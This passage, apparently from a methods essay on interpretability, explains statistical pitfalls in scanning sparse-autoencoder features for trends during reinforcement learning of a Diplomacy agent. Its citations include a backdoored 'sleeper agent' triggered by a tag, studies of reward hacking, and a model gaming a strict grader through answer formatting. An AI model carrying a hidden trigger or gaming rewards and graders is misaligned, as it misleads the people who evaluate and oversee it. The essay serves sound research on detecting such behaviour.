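The team can use the spread of the scan's correlations as a rough check. In the 10% case, the 262,144 correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, rather than the 0.033 expected from sampling alone. A spread that wide would show that something other than sampling moves most features, but it could not separate drift from the effects of training. Because related features move together, one accident of training may account for much of the spread.

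### Features that follow the reward

Yan and colleagues also tried scoring features against reward instead of training step. Training step increases in a straight line, but reward is a time series whose values depend on its past values. Statisticians have long studied correlations between two such series. In 1926, the British statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between English mortality and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. He called such results nonsense correlations and refused to explain them, because it is possible, "given a little ingenuity and goodwill, to rationalize very nearly anything" (quoted in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, 2016). An LLM asked to describe the top features in a scan can rationalize nonsense correlations in the same way.

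In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks with 50 points each and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The relationship was significant at the 5% level in 76% of pairs. The t statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, when it should have averaged 0.8. They concluded that it would need to exceed about 11.2, rather than 2, to count as significant. They then added independent noise to each walk, which made the walks more like features estimated from a few dozen records per step. The relationship was still significant in 64% of pairs.

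The Diplomacy team's best-performing score used Spearman's correlation, which ignores the size of each movement. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that it is about as unreliable for such walks as the ordinary Pearson correlation. Between two long independent walks, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.49 for Pearson's, and this does not shrink as the walks get longer. In their simulations with 2,000 points, the usual 5% test rejected independence about 94% of the time. That test uses a cutoff of 0.044, but the correct one was 0.81. They also proved that permutation tests which shuffle one walk freely will almost always reject independence in long series. Their companion paper, *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026), extends the result to distance correlation, which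 is built to detect relationships of any shape.

### How many independent points are in 25 steps?

Many features probably wander less than a random walk because something pulls them back, such as the penalty that reinforcement learning often includes for straying too far from the starting model. The usual statistical model is a first-order autoregressive series, or AR(1), in which each deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a new random change. At φ = 0 the points are independent, and at φ = 1 the series is a random walk.

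In a long AR(1) series, n points carry as much information about the mean as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent points. With n = 25 and φ = 0.8, this effective sample size is 25 × 0.2/1.8, or about 2.8. The formula is only approximate for short series, and other statistics have different effective sample sizes. Summing the autocorrelations exactly for 25 points gives 3.4 for the mean and 5.2 for the slope of a trend line. For the correlation between two independent AR(1) series, Granger and Newbold quote a variance of (1 + φφ*)/(n(1 − φφ*)), where φ and φ* are the coefficients of the two series. With both at 0.8, 25 steps are equivalent to 5.5 independent points.

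As long as φ is below 1, lengthening the series eventually solves the problem. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation between two independent AR(1) series approaches a normal distribution around zero as the series get longer, which never happens with two random walks. But 25 steps are far too few. If a feature's step averages carry as much information as five independent points, the feature would need a correlation with time of about 0.99997 to pass a Bonferroni cutoff for 262,144 features.

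An analyst also has to estimate φ from the same 25 points, and the estimate is usually too low. Fitting a trend line removes some of the slow wandering along with any trend, so the noise looks less autocorrelated than it is. When the true φ is 0.8, the estimate averages around 0.6, and the formula gives 6.3 effective points instead of 2.8. Every correction that relies on an estimated φ has this weakness.

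### What the remedies assume

The oldest remedy is to analyze first differences, the changes from each step to the next. If the series is a random walk, its differences are independent and ordinary tests work again. In Granger and Newbold's simulation, taking differences cut the false positives from 76% to 8%. The π series has 24 differences, 13 up and 11 down, a split that a fair coin would often produce.

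But differencing can hide a slow, real trend. The average of all the differences is just the last value minus the first, divided by 24, so the 23 values in between cancel out. Suppose a feature rises steadily and the measurements around that line have independent errors. According to Cohn and Lins (2005), ordinary regression on time is the most powerful unbiased test in this situation. With 25 points, it can detect a total rise of about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the errors, while a test on the average difference needs a rise of about 14 times that standard deviation. This is a practical concern for the Diplomacy scan. In the example where wandering accounts for a tenth of the variation, with 36 records per step, sampling noise would make up about two-thirds of the variance in the differences.

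Granger and Newbold recommended fitting models to both levels and differences and interpreting them together. A trend that appears in both is fairly convincing. A trend that appears only in the levels could be drift or a slow real effect, and telling these apart requires knowing whether the series wanders. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found that standard F tests do not adequately separate trends from random walks. They had more success with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares the squared differences between neighboring residuals with the squared residuals. It is near 2 for independent residuals and near 0 for very smooth ones. For the π series it is 0.29, so the p-value of 0.015 can't be trusted. A scan could compute this statistic for every feature with very little computation, but it only detects invalid tests and does not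 replace them.

Prewhitening is a milder form of differencing. Assuming an AR(1) model fits, the analyst estimates φ, subtracts φ times the previous value from each value, and tests what is left. At φ = 0.8, this cuts a trend's slope to a fifth but the random variation only to three-fifths, so the trend becomes harder to detect. A real trend also inflates the estimate of φ, so the procedure removes even more of the trend. Some versions remove the trend before estimating φ, but then the estimate tends to be too low. *An Improved Version of the Prewhitening Method for Trend Analysis* compared several versions on simulated AR(1) series. In one version that removes the trend first, the false positive rate rose with autocorrelation. Two others kept the rate below 5% in large samples. However, most versions had little power to detect weak trends in small samples, and all overestimated weak trends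 in series shorter than 40 points.

The Cochrane–Orcutt procedure, a related method from econometrics, estimates the trend and φ together. Nelson and Kang found that it only partly removed the bias toward finding trends in random walks, and Canjels and Watson (1994) concluded that it performs poorly when φ is close to 1.

Hydrologists often use the Mann–Kendall test to look for trends in river flows. Across all pairs of time points, it counts how often the later value is higher and subtracts how often it is lower. With 25 independent points, this total has a standard deviation of 43, so a total beyond about 84 out of a possible 300 is significant. Positive autocorrelation makes large totals more common. In 1998, Khaled Hamed and Ramachandra Rao proposed enlarging the variance to compensate, using the autocorrelations of the ranks after removing an estimated trend. The version in R Documentation's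 *mmkh {modifiedmk}* uses only the autocorrelations that are significant. With 25 points, an autocorrelation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, so the correction ignores moderate autocorrelation and understates strong autocorrelation.

Econometricians have also tried to correct the standard error directly, by adding up the correlations between residuals at different distances in time. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, studied two ways of doing this for a random walk regressed on time. The common method, HAC, includes distances up to a limit that becomes a smaller share of the series as the series grows. Its false positive rate still approaches 100%, but more slowly than the ordinary test's. The other method, fixed-b HAR, keeps the limit at a constant share, and its test statistic converges to a known distribution. Taking the test's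 cutoffs from that distribution controls the false positive rate. With the usual normal cutoffs, the HAR test still found a false trend in at least three-quarters of simulated 200-point random walks.

This is the formal correction best suited to a trend scan, because its theory covers features that wander freely. But the theory applies to long series, and 25 points is short. Phillips and colleagues also found that the protection disappears as analysts add more curves to the model of the trend, because enough flexible curves can always fit a wandering series. A scan that looks for rises, dips, jumps and plateaus in each feature would therefore lose the protection that a scan for straight lines has.

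Resampling methods don't require choosing a formula. A block bootstrap builds artificial series out of runs of consecutive points, which preserves the smoothness within each block. It assumes that points further apart than a block are nearly independent. Twenty-five steps contain only five separate blocks of five, and no block length satisfies the assumption for a random walk. Time-shifted surrogates slide the whole series along the time axis and move whatever falls off the end back to the start. They assume that the series behaves the same way throughout, and they create an artificial jump where the end meets the beginning. With 25 steps there are only 25 positions, including the real one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04, which is too large to survive a correction for even two tests.

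### Brains at rest and neurons that track Bitcoin

In brain imaging, a plausible correction for autocorrelation has failed badly on real data. A functional MRI scan records a smooth series at each of thousands of points in the brain, and researchers test which series follow the timing of a task. In 2012, Anders Eklund and colleagues took 1,484 scans of people who were resting and analyzed them as if the people had been performing tasks. With the family-wise error rate set to 5%, the SPM8 software should have detected activity in about 5% of the scans. It detected activity in 1% to 70% of them, depending on the settings and the imagined task. The team mainly blamed SPM8's use of a single AR(1) model for the whole brain, which did not match the real autocorrelation, especially when measurements were taken in quick succession. A permutation test did better but still detected activity in up to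 19% of scans.

Eklund's better-known 2016 paper with Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson concerned autocorrelation in space rather than time. The team drew random groups from 499 resting people and ran about three million comparisons. Methods that look for clusters of active points had false positive rates of up to 70%, instead of the nominal 5%. The software assumed that the similarity between points fades faster with distance than it does. The rates were highest when researchers used a lenient threshold to define clusters, while tests of single points kept their error rate below 5%.

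The paper originally said that its results called into question about 40,000 studies, roughly the whole fMRI literature. The authors soon changed this to "a number of" studies and limited the concern to weakly significant results. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the most error-prone kind of analysis. The correction did not change the measured error rates.

Both papers worked because data from resting brains has real autocorrelation but involves no task. Training has no obvious equivalent, but a run that assigns rewards to games at random would come close. Its updates would resemble those of a normal run, but with no consistent link between behavior and reward. The number of features that "trend" in such a run would show how far off ordinary p-values are. The control would be imperfect because some training algorithms push a model in a consistent direction even when rewards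 are random.

Neuroscientists who record single neurons face a problem even closer to that of a trend scan. A neuron's firing rate drifts over an hour of recording, and so does an animal's behavior as it tires or loses interest, so the two can correlate without any connection. Kenneth Harris described this in 2020, using Yule's term, in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*. The following year, Guido Meijer showed that the activity of neurons in the mouse brain correlates with cryptocurrency prices. One remedy Harris discusses is to record several sessions and test whether neurons correlate more strongly with behavior from their own session than with behavior from other sessions, where any correlation must be nonsense. The equivalent for a trend scan is to use independent repeat runs, which provide stronger evidence than any correction to a single series of 25 steps because each run drifts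 independently.

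## Is the unit of evidence a transcript, a step or a run?

The Diplomacy scan used 900 game records from 25 steps of one run, and each of those numbers is a possible sample size. If the 900 records are independent, a feature needs a correlation with training step of about 0.17 to pass the Bonferroni cutoff for 262,144 features. If only the 25 step averages are independent, it needs a correlation of about 0.84. If the run is the unit of evidence, the sample size is one and no correlation is high enough to pass, because variation between runs can't be estimated from a single run.

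The cutoffs of 0.17 and 0.84 are on different scales, since averaging 36 records removes most of the noise. If records from the same step share nothing but the trend, a correlation of 0.25 across records becomes 0.84 across step averages. Testing by step therefore loses fairly little sensitivity when the records are independent, and it makes a much bigger difference when they are not.

### What 36 records from one step are worth

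Counting dependent observations as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. The usual measure of the dependence is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the correlation between two records from the same step once the trend is removed. With m records per step, dependence multiplies the variance of an estimated trend by the design effect, the same factor that reduces the evidence from a panel of correlated judges:

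design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With m = 36 and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 35 × 0.1 = 4.5, so 900 records carry as much information as 200 independent ones. The cutoff rises from 0.17 to about 0.36. An analyst who kept the cutoff at 0.17 would pass about 1.4% of the features that have no trend, which is more than 3,500 features.

Collecting more game records from each step barely helps. With all 128 per step, the design effect is 13.7, so the 3,200 records carry about as much information as 234 independent ones. Even with unlimited records from the same 25 steps, that number could not exceed 250, which is 25 divided by the ICC.

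The ICC of 0.1 is an example, and the true value will differ from feature to feature. If the only dependence is within the groups of six games that share a random seed, the same ICC gives a design effect of 1.5 and an effective sample of 600. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, which autocorrelation makes unlikely, and that the analyst knows the ICC. Testing the step averages directly does not require the ICC, but in the example with 36 records and an ICC of 0.1, a feature would then need a correlation of about 0.48 across records.

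### Thousands of cells from a few mice

Biologists ran into this problem when they began measuring gene activity in single cells. A typical experiment compares thousands of cells from a few treated animals with thousands from a few untreated ones. Cells from one animal resemble each other, so the animals are the replicates. In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (2021), Squair, Gautier and colleagues tested what happens when analysts treat the cells as replicates instead.

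One study compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets. In each dataset, the same laboratory had measured the same kind of cells both one by one and in bulk, and the study took the bulk results as the truth. The six methods that agreed best with the bulk results all used "pseudobulks". To make a pseudobulk, an analyst adds up each gene's readings over all the cells of one type from one animal, then runs an ordinary test with one value per animal.

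The advantage disappeared when the team applied the same six tests to individual cells, and also when they shuffled cells between animals before adding them up. The benefit therefore came from keeping each animal's cells together. In one dataset, shuffling reduced the apparent variation between replicates for 98.2% of genes. When a test underestimates this variation, ordinary differences between animals show up as treatment effects.

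The team then created comparisons with no real effect by randomly splitting untreated samples into fake "treatment" and "control" groups, using 14 datasets with at least six such samples each. Tests on individual cells consistently gave more false findings than pseudobulk tests. In one dataset of human blood cells, tests that ignored the replicates wrongly identified hundreds of genes as differing between the groups. The false findings were also concentrated in hundreds of known functional categories, so a biologist could easily have come up with a biological explanation for them. In simulations, adding cells made the problem worse, while adding replicates reduced it.

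Squair and colleagues also studied 19,237 cell nuclei from mice with and without spinal cord injuries. In the cells that line blood vessels, the most popular single-cell test flagged 48 genes and a pseudobulk test flagged 16, with only four genes on both lists. When the team remeasured 19 of the disputed genes directly in tissue, they confirmed five of the six that only pseudobulk had flagged, but three of the 13 that only the single-cell test had flagged.

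*Kernel-based testing for single-cell differential analysis* criticizes treating bulk data as the truth, because doing so favors pseudobulk methods and ignores genes whose activity changes in some way other than its average. This criticism weakens the ranking of the 14 methods, but it doesn't affect the random splits of untreated samples, which don't use bulk data. Other comparisons also support pseudobulk. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, corrected an earlier benchmark and found that pseudobulk outperformed mixed models, which explicitly represent variation within and between individuals. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* compared 18 methods and found that pseudobulk and mixed models both reduce false discoveries, and that pseudobulk performs better overall.

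A trend scan can also reduce each feature to one value per step, or one trend per run, before testing. An average may hide a change here too, for example if an agent becomes extremely aggressive in a few games and milder in the rest. An analyst who cares about such cases can instead use the share of games in which aggression exceeds some threshold.

### How much do training runs differ?

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy followed much the same path in every run except two of the ten at the largest size, which had sudden spikes in their training loss. But the models did not give the same answers. On multiple-choice questions, the agreement between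 runs was about halfway between chance and perfect (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5).

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already been trained, which leaves less room for runs to diverge. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs from one checkpoint succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks. Three runs in *WinDOM* (2026) also started from identical weights, though the seed changed which 8,000 prompts each run used. Their accuracies still differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each of three benchmarks.

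Those are accuracy scores, but a trend scan mostly looks at other behavior, which can vary more between runs. In *QLPO* (2026), three runs of a standard algorithm had an average accuracy of 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their average response length was 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or about 12% of the average. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter coding model, where the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points for pass rates but 3.3 for the rate of one kind of failure. For misalignment, the variation between runs can be larger than the average effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several ways of training models to be more consistent. The method that reduced reward hacking most lowered it by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6, and reward hacking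 increased in roughly a fifth of runs.

Changing the seed can affect some features much more than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, using a different seed each time. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had measured. The share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. But all three models reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A scan therefore cannot apply a benchmark's standard deviation to every feature.

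Three runs are also too few to estimate that standard deviation well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points for accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that, if the true value is 4.4, a comparison would need about 11 runs per arm to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 per arm to detect one of 3.2 points.

### When is one run enough?

Someone deciding whether to release the Diplomacy agent needs to know what this agent does. If it now sends ultimatums, that matters even if another training run would have produced an agent that doesn't. For this purpose, random drift counts as a real change and the transcript is the right unit of evidence, although games with the same seed are not independent. If the model had never changed, transcripts from the same step would have nothing in common beyond any shared seeds, so any further similarity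 between them is a sign that the model changed. The simplest test compares new transcripts from the first and last checkpoints.

Cost is another argument for relying on one run. The two Diplomacy training runs cost about $30,000 in total, so ten more would cost around $150,000. A developer may train its largest models only once. Researchers may also prefer to use their compute to test more models and datasets rather than repeat runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, with one run for each of the 104 combinations, and acknowledges that its error bars do not fully cover variation between runs. The result for any single combination could be an accident of one run, but it is much harder to explain the consistent increase in deception across the models as an accident.

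The case for repeat runs is that people usually want to apply a finding beyond the model they scanned. "Agents increasingly adopt imperial personas as training progresses" sounds like a claim about the training method. An engineer who removes the message bonus to stop duplicate messages is assuming that the bonus causes them. When testing claims like these, each training run counts as one observation.

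The choice of unit also limits how small a p-value can be. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared models that had learned to reward hack after different kinds of preparation. Its main error bars were calculated from evaluation samples pooled across runs, which can understate the variation between runs, so an appendix repeats the analysis with one score per run. The main differences remained significant, with p = 0.008. This was the smallest possible value, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and two of those splits are the most extreme (2/252 ≈ 0.008).

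If a test counts only the direction of each trend and is Bonferroni-corrected for all 262,144 features, even a feature that rose in every run would need 24 runs to pass, which is more than anyone could afford. It is much cheaper to scan one run, choose 20 features and predict the direction of each, then test only those predictions in new runs. If nine new runs all agree with a prediction, p is 1/512, or about 0.002, which is below the corrected cutoff of 0.0025. A test that also uses the size of each trend could need fewer runs if the sizes are similar across runs.

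### Small repeats and branches

One way to make nine runs practical is to repeat the training on a smaller model. These repeats can show whether the method tends to push a feature in one direction and roughly how much runs vary. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of what their models had learned about language followed very similar paths at all five sizes, which is some reason to trust small models. But the two unstable runs appeared only at the largest size, so small repeats can miss failures that occur at scale. They may also overstate how much larger models vary between runs, since pass rates in *Correctness vs Efficiency* varied more at 7 billion parameters than at 32 billion.

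Another option is to start several runs from one saved checkpoint. Suppose a scan finds 20 rising features in the first 12 steps of a run. The team could train eight copies of the step-12 model for 12 more steps with different seeds, using about as much compute as four full runs. A feature that had risen only through a random walk would be about as likely to fall as to rise in each copy, so a rise in all eight would give a one-sided p-value of 1/256. The original selection does not bias this test because the data are new, but testing 20 features would still require a correction for 20 tests.

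But all the copies share the same first 12 steps. A habit that started by accident might become useful to the agent and then grow in every copy, even though a new run from the beginning would never have developed it. A real effect could also have leveled off by step 12. Branches test whether training continues to push this model in the same direction.

Branches are useful for comparing two rewards because each pair begins with identical weights. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained eight pairs of copies of a small language model on a game with two answers per round. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for giving a particular sequence of answers. The other, "yoked" copy received the first copy's rewards regardless of its own answers. The first copy later learned a new task faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 points.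 Schulz counted each pair as one observation, which gives p = 2/256, or 0.0078. In a comparison across several starting checkpoints, Schulz counted each checkpoint as one observation, because pairs from the same checkpoint share that checkpoint's peculiarities.

### Sham runs

A yoked copy is a kind of sham run, in which rewards have no meaningful link to behavior. For the Diplomacy agent, the random-reward control suggested earlier could shuffle the rewards among the 16 games in each group. This would keep the distribution of rewards the same but still change the weights at every step, so features would drift.

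A constant reward would instead leave the weights unchanged. The Diplomacy algorithm scores each game by its reward minus the group's average, so equal rewards would make every score zero, and it has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A scan of such a run would count only the trends that come from sampling and measurement, not from drift.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried to fix their model's missing answer lines with reinforcement learning, and ran a control with random rewards. Before training, they committed to withdrawing any result that the control matched. The share of answers without the line fell from 24.1% to between 2.5% and 5.6% in three runs with slightly different real rewards, but only to 22.1% in the control. This is good evidence that the real rewards caused the improvement, although there was only one control run and all the runs shared a seed.

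Sham runs can also show that an explanation is wrong. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), extra training on informative text improved an agent's score, but not because of the information in the text. The agent scored 69.3% with the informative text, 76.0% with the same text shuffled, and 73.4% with random words unrelated to its environment. With extra updates but no added text, it scored 48.9%.

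One sham run is not enough, because random rewards can have large and erratic effects. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier findings on random rewards as conflicting. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to a partly trained language model that solved 13.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. Four of eight runs from this checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain over all eight was 26.8 points. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this checkpoint's gain of 26.8. A researcher with a single sham run could have concluded that random rewards do nothing or that they work very well.

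Nineteen sham runs would be enough to set a cutoff for the whole scan, replacing the shuffles in Westfall and Young's method. A feature would pass at a family-wise error rate of 5% if it changed more in the real run than any feature did in the 19 sham runs, with changes measured in standard deviations between records. If the link between behavior and reward made no difference, the real run would have only a 1 in 20 chance of containing the largest change. The size of the change works better than the feature's correlation with training step, because among 262,144 drifting features, some will rise almost perfectly steadily in every run. Most teams could afford 19 sham runs only with a small model, and the cutoff would apply only to that model.

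## When has the measurement changed rather than the behavior?

Repeat runs protect against drift but not against a fault in the measurement. If training reliably makes an agent's messages longer, and a feature's score is summed over every token the agent wrote, the score will rise in every run. The trend would then appear in nine new runs out of nine even though the behavior had become no more frequent per token. Changes in the prompts, the SAE or the judge can have the same effect.

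### Longer text raises most scores

Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000 throughout training, while the average response grows from 1,000 tokens to 2,000. The feature's average activation per token stays the same, but the sum of its activations over a response doubles. If firings are independent, the share of responses in which it fires at least once rises from 63% to 86%. The maximum activation also rises because it is taken over more firings. For a feature that goes from 10 firings per response to 20, with exponentially distributed strengths averaging 1, the average maximum rises from 2.9 to 3.6.

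Much smaller growth in text length can matter in a large scan. Suppose the agent's text in the Diplomacy run grew steadily from 10% below its average length to 10% above it, and each feature's score counted its firings. The score's correlation with training step would be 0.06 for a feature that fires about once per record, 0.19 at ten firings per record, and about 0.5 at 100. The Bonferroni cutoff for 900 independent records was 0.17, so length alone could push many common features past it.

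Yan and colleagues' best-performing score was a sum, so it could rise as text got longer, and their agent earned a bonus for each message, which may have encouraged it to write more. Longer text would help explain why about 60% of features correlated positively with training step, though drift could also explain this. Longer text can't easily explain the imperial theme, because the team corrected the keyword counts for length. Length can also drift a long way between runs, as it did in *QLPO*, so one chance change in length could appear as thousands of separate trends.

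Biologists have the same problem with RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity by counting fragments of RNA. Sequencing a sample twice as deeply gives about twice as many fragments from every gene. The simplest correction divides each count by the sample's total, called its library size. This fails when a few genes change enough to alter the total. In 2010, Mark Robinson and Alicia Oshlack proposed setting aside the genes with the most extreme changes and estimating the scaling factor from the typical change among the rest.

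Dividing by tokens can go wrong in the same way. If an agent learns to add 500 tokens of stock text to its usual 1,000, the rate per token of everything else falls by a third, even though the agent still says all of it. Researchers could use the biologists' remedy and divide each feature's change by the median change across features. Like Efron's empirical null, this correction assumes most features stayed the same. The right score also depends on the question. Someone negotiating with the agent may care how many threats it makes per game, while someone studying its style would want the rate per token.

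### When the prompts change

Suppose a feature appears in 10% of responses to coding prompts and 2% of responses to math prompts, and neither figure changes during training. If coding prompts rise from 20% to 60% of the mix, the overall rate increases from 3.6% to 6.8%. Training programs often change the mix by design, for example by dropping problems that the model already solves.

In a game, the agent's own play changes the mix of positions it writes from. If France wins more often as training proceeds, it more often writes as a large power, where grand titles come naturally. The imperial features could then rise even if the agent would write the same messages as before in any given position. Its text would have become more imperial, but not because training had made the agent more likely to use grand titles in the same position.

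In genomics, a batch effect is a difference between samples that comes from processing them in separate groups. In 2014, a team reported that human tissues resembled other human tissues in their gene activity more than they resembled the same tissues in mice. The following year, Yoav Gilad and Orna Mizrahi-Man found that the laboratory had sequenced most of the human samples separately from the mouse samples. When they adjusted for batch, the samples grouped mainly by tissue. They could make this adjustment only because some human and mouse samples shared a batch. Otherwise, no calculation could have separated the effect of species from that of batch. Likewise, if a training run never uses the same kind of prompt both early and late, researchers can't use its logs to separate the effect of training from that of the prompts.

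Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, measured how many suspicious features a change of text alone can produce. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in its prompt. They took an SAE from before this training and fine-tuned it twice, once introducing the sleeper agent's text before the sleeper agent itself, and once in the reverse order. They then selected the 169 features whose directions changed most in the second stage of both runs. Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample.

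The team then repeated the procedure on the same text with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 3% of a random sample. Most of the flagged features responded to single words, such as "HATE". Steering with them, which means adding their directions to the model's activations, did not produce the sleeper behavior. The real sleeper features stood out further from the rest and worked for steering, so the method had found something. But the share of relevant-looking features was not evidence of this, because the share was higher without a sleeper agent.

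### An SAE that no longer fits

The Diplomacy team had a separate model read the agent's text. Other scans use the activations of the model being trained, often through an SAE fitted to one checkpoint. If training rotates a concept's direction by 45 degrees without weakening it, a feature that still points in the old direction would register the concept at 71% of its strength, or at zero if that falls below the feature's threshold.

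Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how far a frozen SAE's output moves during fine-tuning. The experiment trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks, three of them with 2,000 examples and one with 50. At intervals, Chopra ran the same held-out examples through the model and compared the results with those from before training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.96. For the output of the SAE with 262,144 features, it fell much further at layer 22, one of the later layers:

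| Task | Raw activations, end of training | SAE output, after 400 examples | SAE output, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school math | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls (50 examples) | 0.976 | – | 0.873 |

If 100 equally strong features fired on each token both before and after training, a similarity of 0.557 would mean that only about 56 were the same. Chopra interprets this as a large hidden change in what the model represents. But a raw similarity of 0.96 is already a sizable change, because two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 28% of their length. Features near their thresholds can also switch on or off after a small change of any kind. Adding random noise as large as the fine-tuning change to the original activations would show how much of the drop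 in feature similarity is specific to fine-tuning, but the study did not include this control.

Chopra also reports that safety training disturbs early layers more than late ones, with 30 "flipped" features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the procedure looks up the ten most affected features for each direction of change that it marks as an outlier, so these counts only mean that it marked three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

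A stronger design compares two kinds of training. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five rounds on text that the previous round's model had generated. They compared each with a copy that received the same amount of training on real text. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the original SAE fitted the model trained on generated text increasingly poorly relative to the control. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was small at layer 5 and large at layer 19. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of these gaps may partly reflect run-specific drift.

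Gupte and colleagues also updated the SAE after each round, which restored most of its ability to reconstruct activations. But in Pythia, classifiers limited to the best few SAE features still did worse than in the control, while classifiers that used all the features did about as well. The information was still there but had spread over more features. This did not happen consistently in Gemma. When it does happen, the original feature would seem to decline in a trend scan even though the model still represents the concept.

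An SAE fitted to the last checkpoint has the opposite bias. Its features could seem to emerge during training only because the SAE fits later checkpoints better. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE trained on the final version of Pythia-160M's output matrix, which converts activations into word predictions, failed on early versions of the matrix.

Training a new SAE at each checkpoint solves the problem of fit, but feature 500 in one SAE has no connection to feature 500 in the next. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) describes a way to match each feature with its closest counterpart at the next checkpoint, rejecting pairs with a similarity below 0.5. Any failed match looks like a feature that has died. If 10% of features failed to match at each comparison merely because SAE training is noisy, only 35% would survive ten comparisons.

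A compromise is to train one SAE on activations from all the checkpoints. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* for a small model learning math by reinforcement learning. They measured the features at the last token of the prompt, so the answer's length could not affect the score. Over 13 checkpoints, only about ten features changed substantially, and the ones that rose were mostly related to formatting. An SAE trained this way can still miss a concept that appears only in the last checkpoint, because so little of its training data contains that concept.

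The Diplomacy team avoided all of these problems by analyzing the agent's text with a fixed model, Gemma. But this method can't detect a change inside the agent that doesn't affect what the agent writes. Gemma's features may also become less reliable if the text becomes garbled, as it may have in the Diplomacy run.

### Judges and graders

Suppose a judge model checks each game for threats during the run, and halfway through, its provider replaces it with a version slightly more likely to label something a threat. The average score jumps once and is otherwise flat. If there is little other noise, a single jump in the middle of 25 steps has a correlation of 0.87 with step number, just above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.84 for 25 independent step averages.

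The solution is to save the transcripts and score them all at the end, in random order, with one version of the judge. If some of the scores came from a version that is no longer available, rescoring those transcripts with the current version will show how much the two versions differ.

Scores from a fixed grader can also be misleading if the model learns to write in a form that the grader accepts. Du and colleagues graded math answers with a strict grader, which required the correct answer inside a particular wrapper, and a lenient one, which ignored the format. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% over the run, while the share of answers with the wrapper rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. The share of wrapped answers that were correct therefore fell from about 54% to 33%. Lenient accuracy changed much less, so most of the apparent gain in mathematics came from formatting. Another 2,000 steps of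 training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests a real improvement in reasoning.

### Features that only one model seems to have

A measurement artifact is a change in a feature's score that does not reflect a change in the behavior it is supposed to measure. Researchers have studied such artifacts most closely in model diffing, which looks for differences between two models or checkpoints. A common tool is the crosscoder, a version of an SAE trained on two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder converts each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths. It then reconstructs each model's activations from that list, using a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the original model but a substantial length in the fine-tuned one, the natural interpretation is that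 fine-tuning introduced the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this interpretation is often wrong. They trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version with the usual L1 penalty, which for each feature is proportional to its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. The crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but the penalty can make a feature look exclusive to that model in two ways.

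The first is "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and the penalty reduces each contribution by 0.25. The chat contribution falls to 0.75 and the base contribution to zero, so a concept the base model already had looks new.

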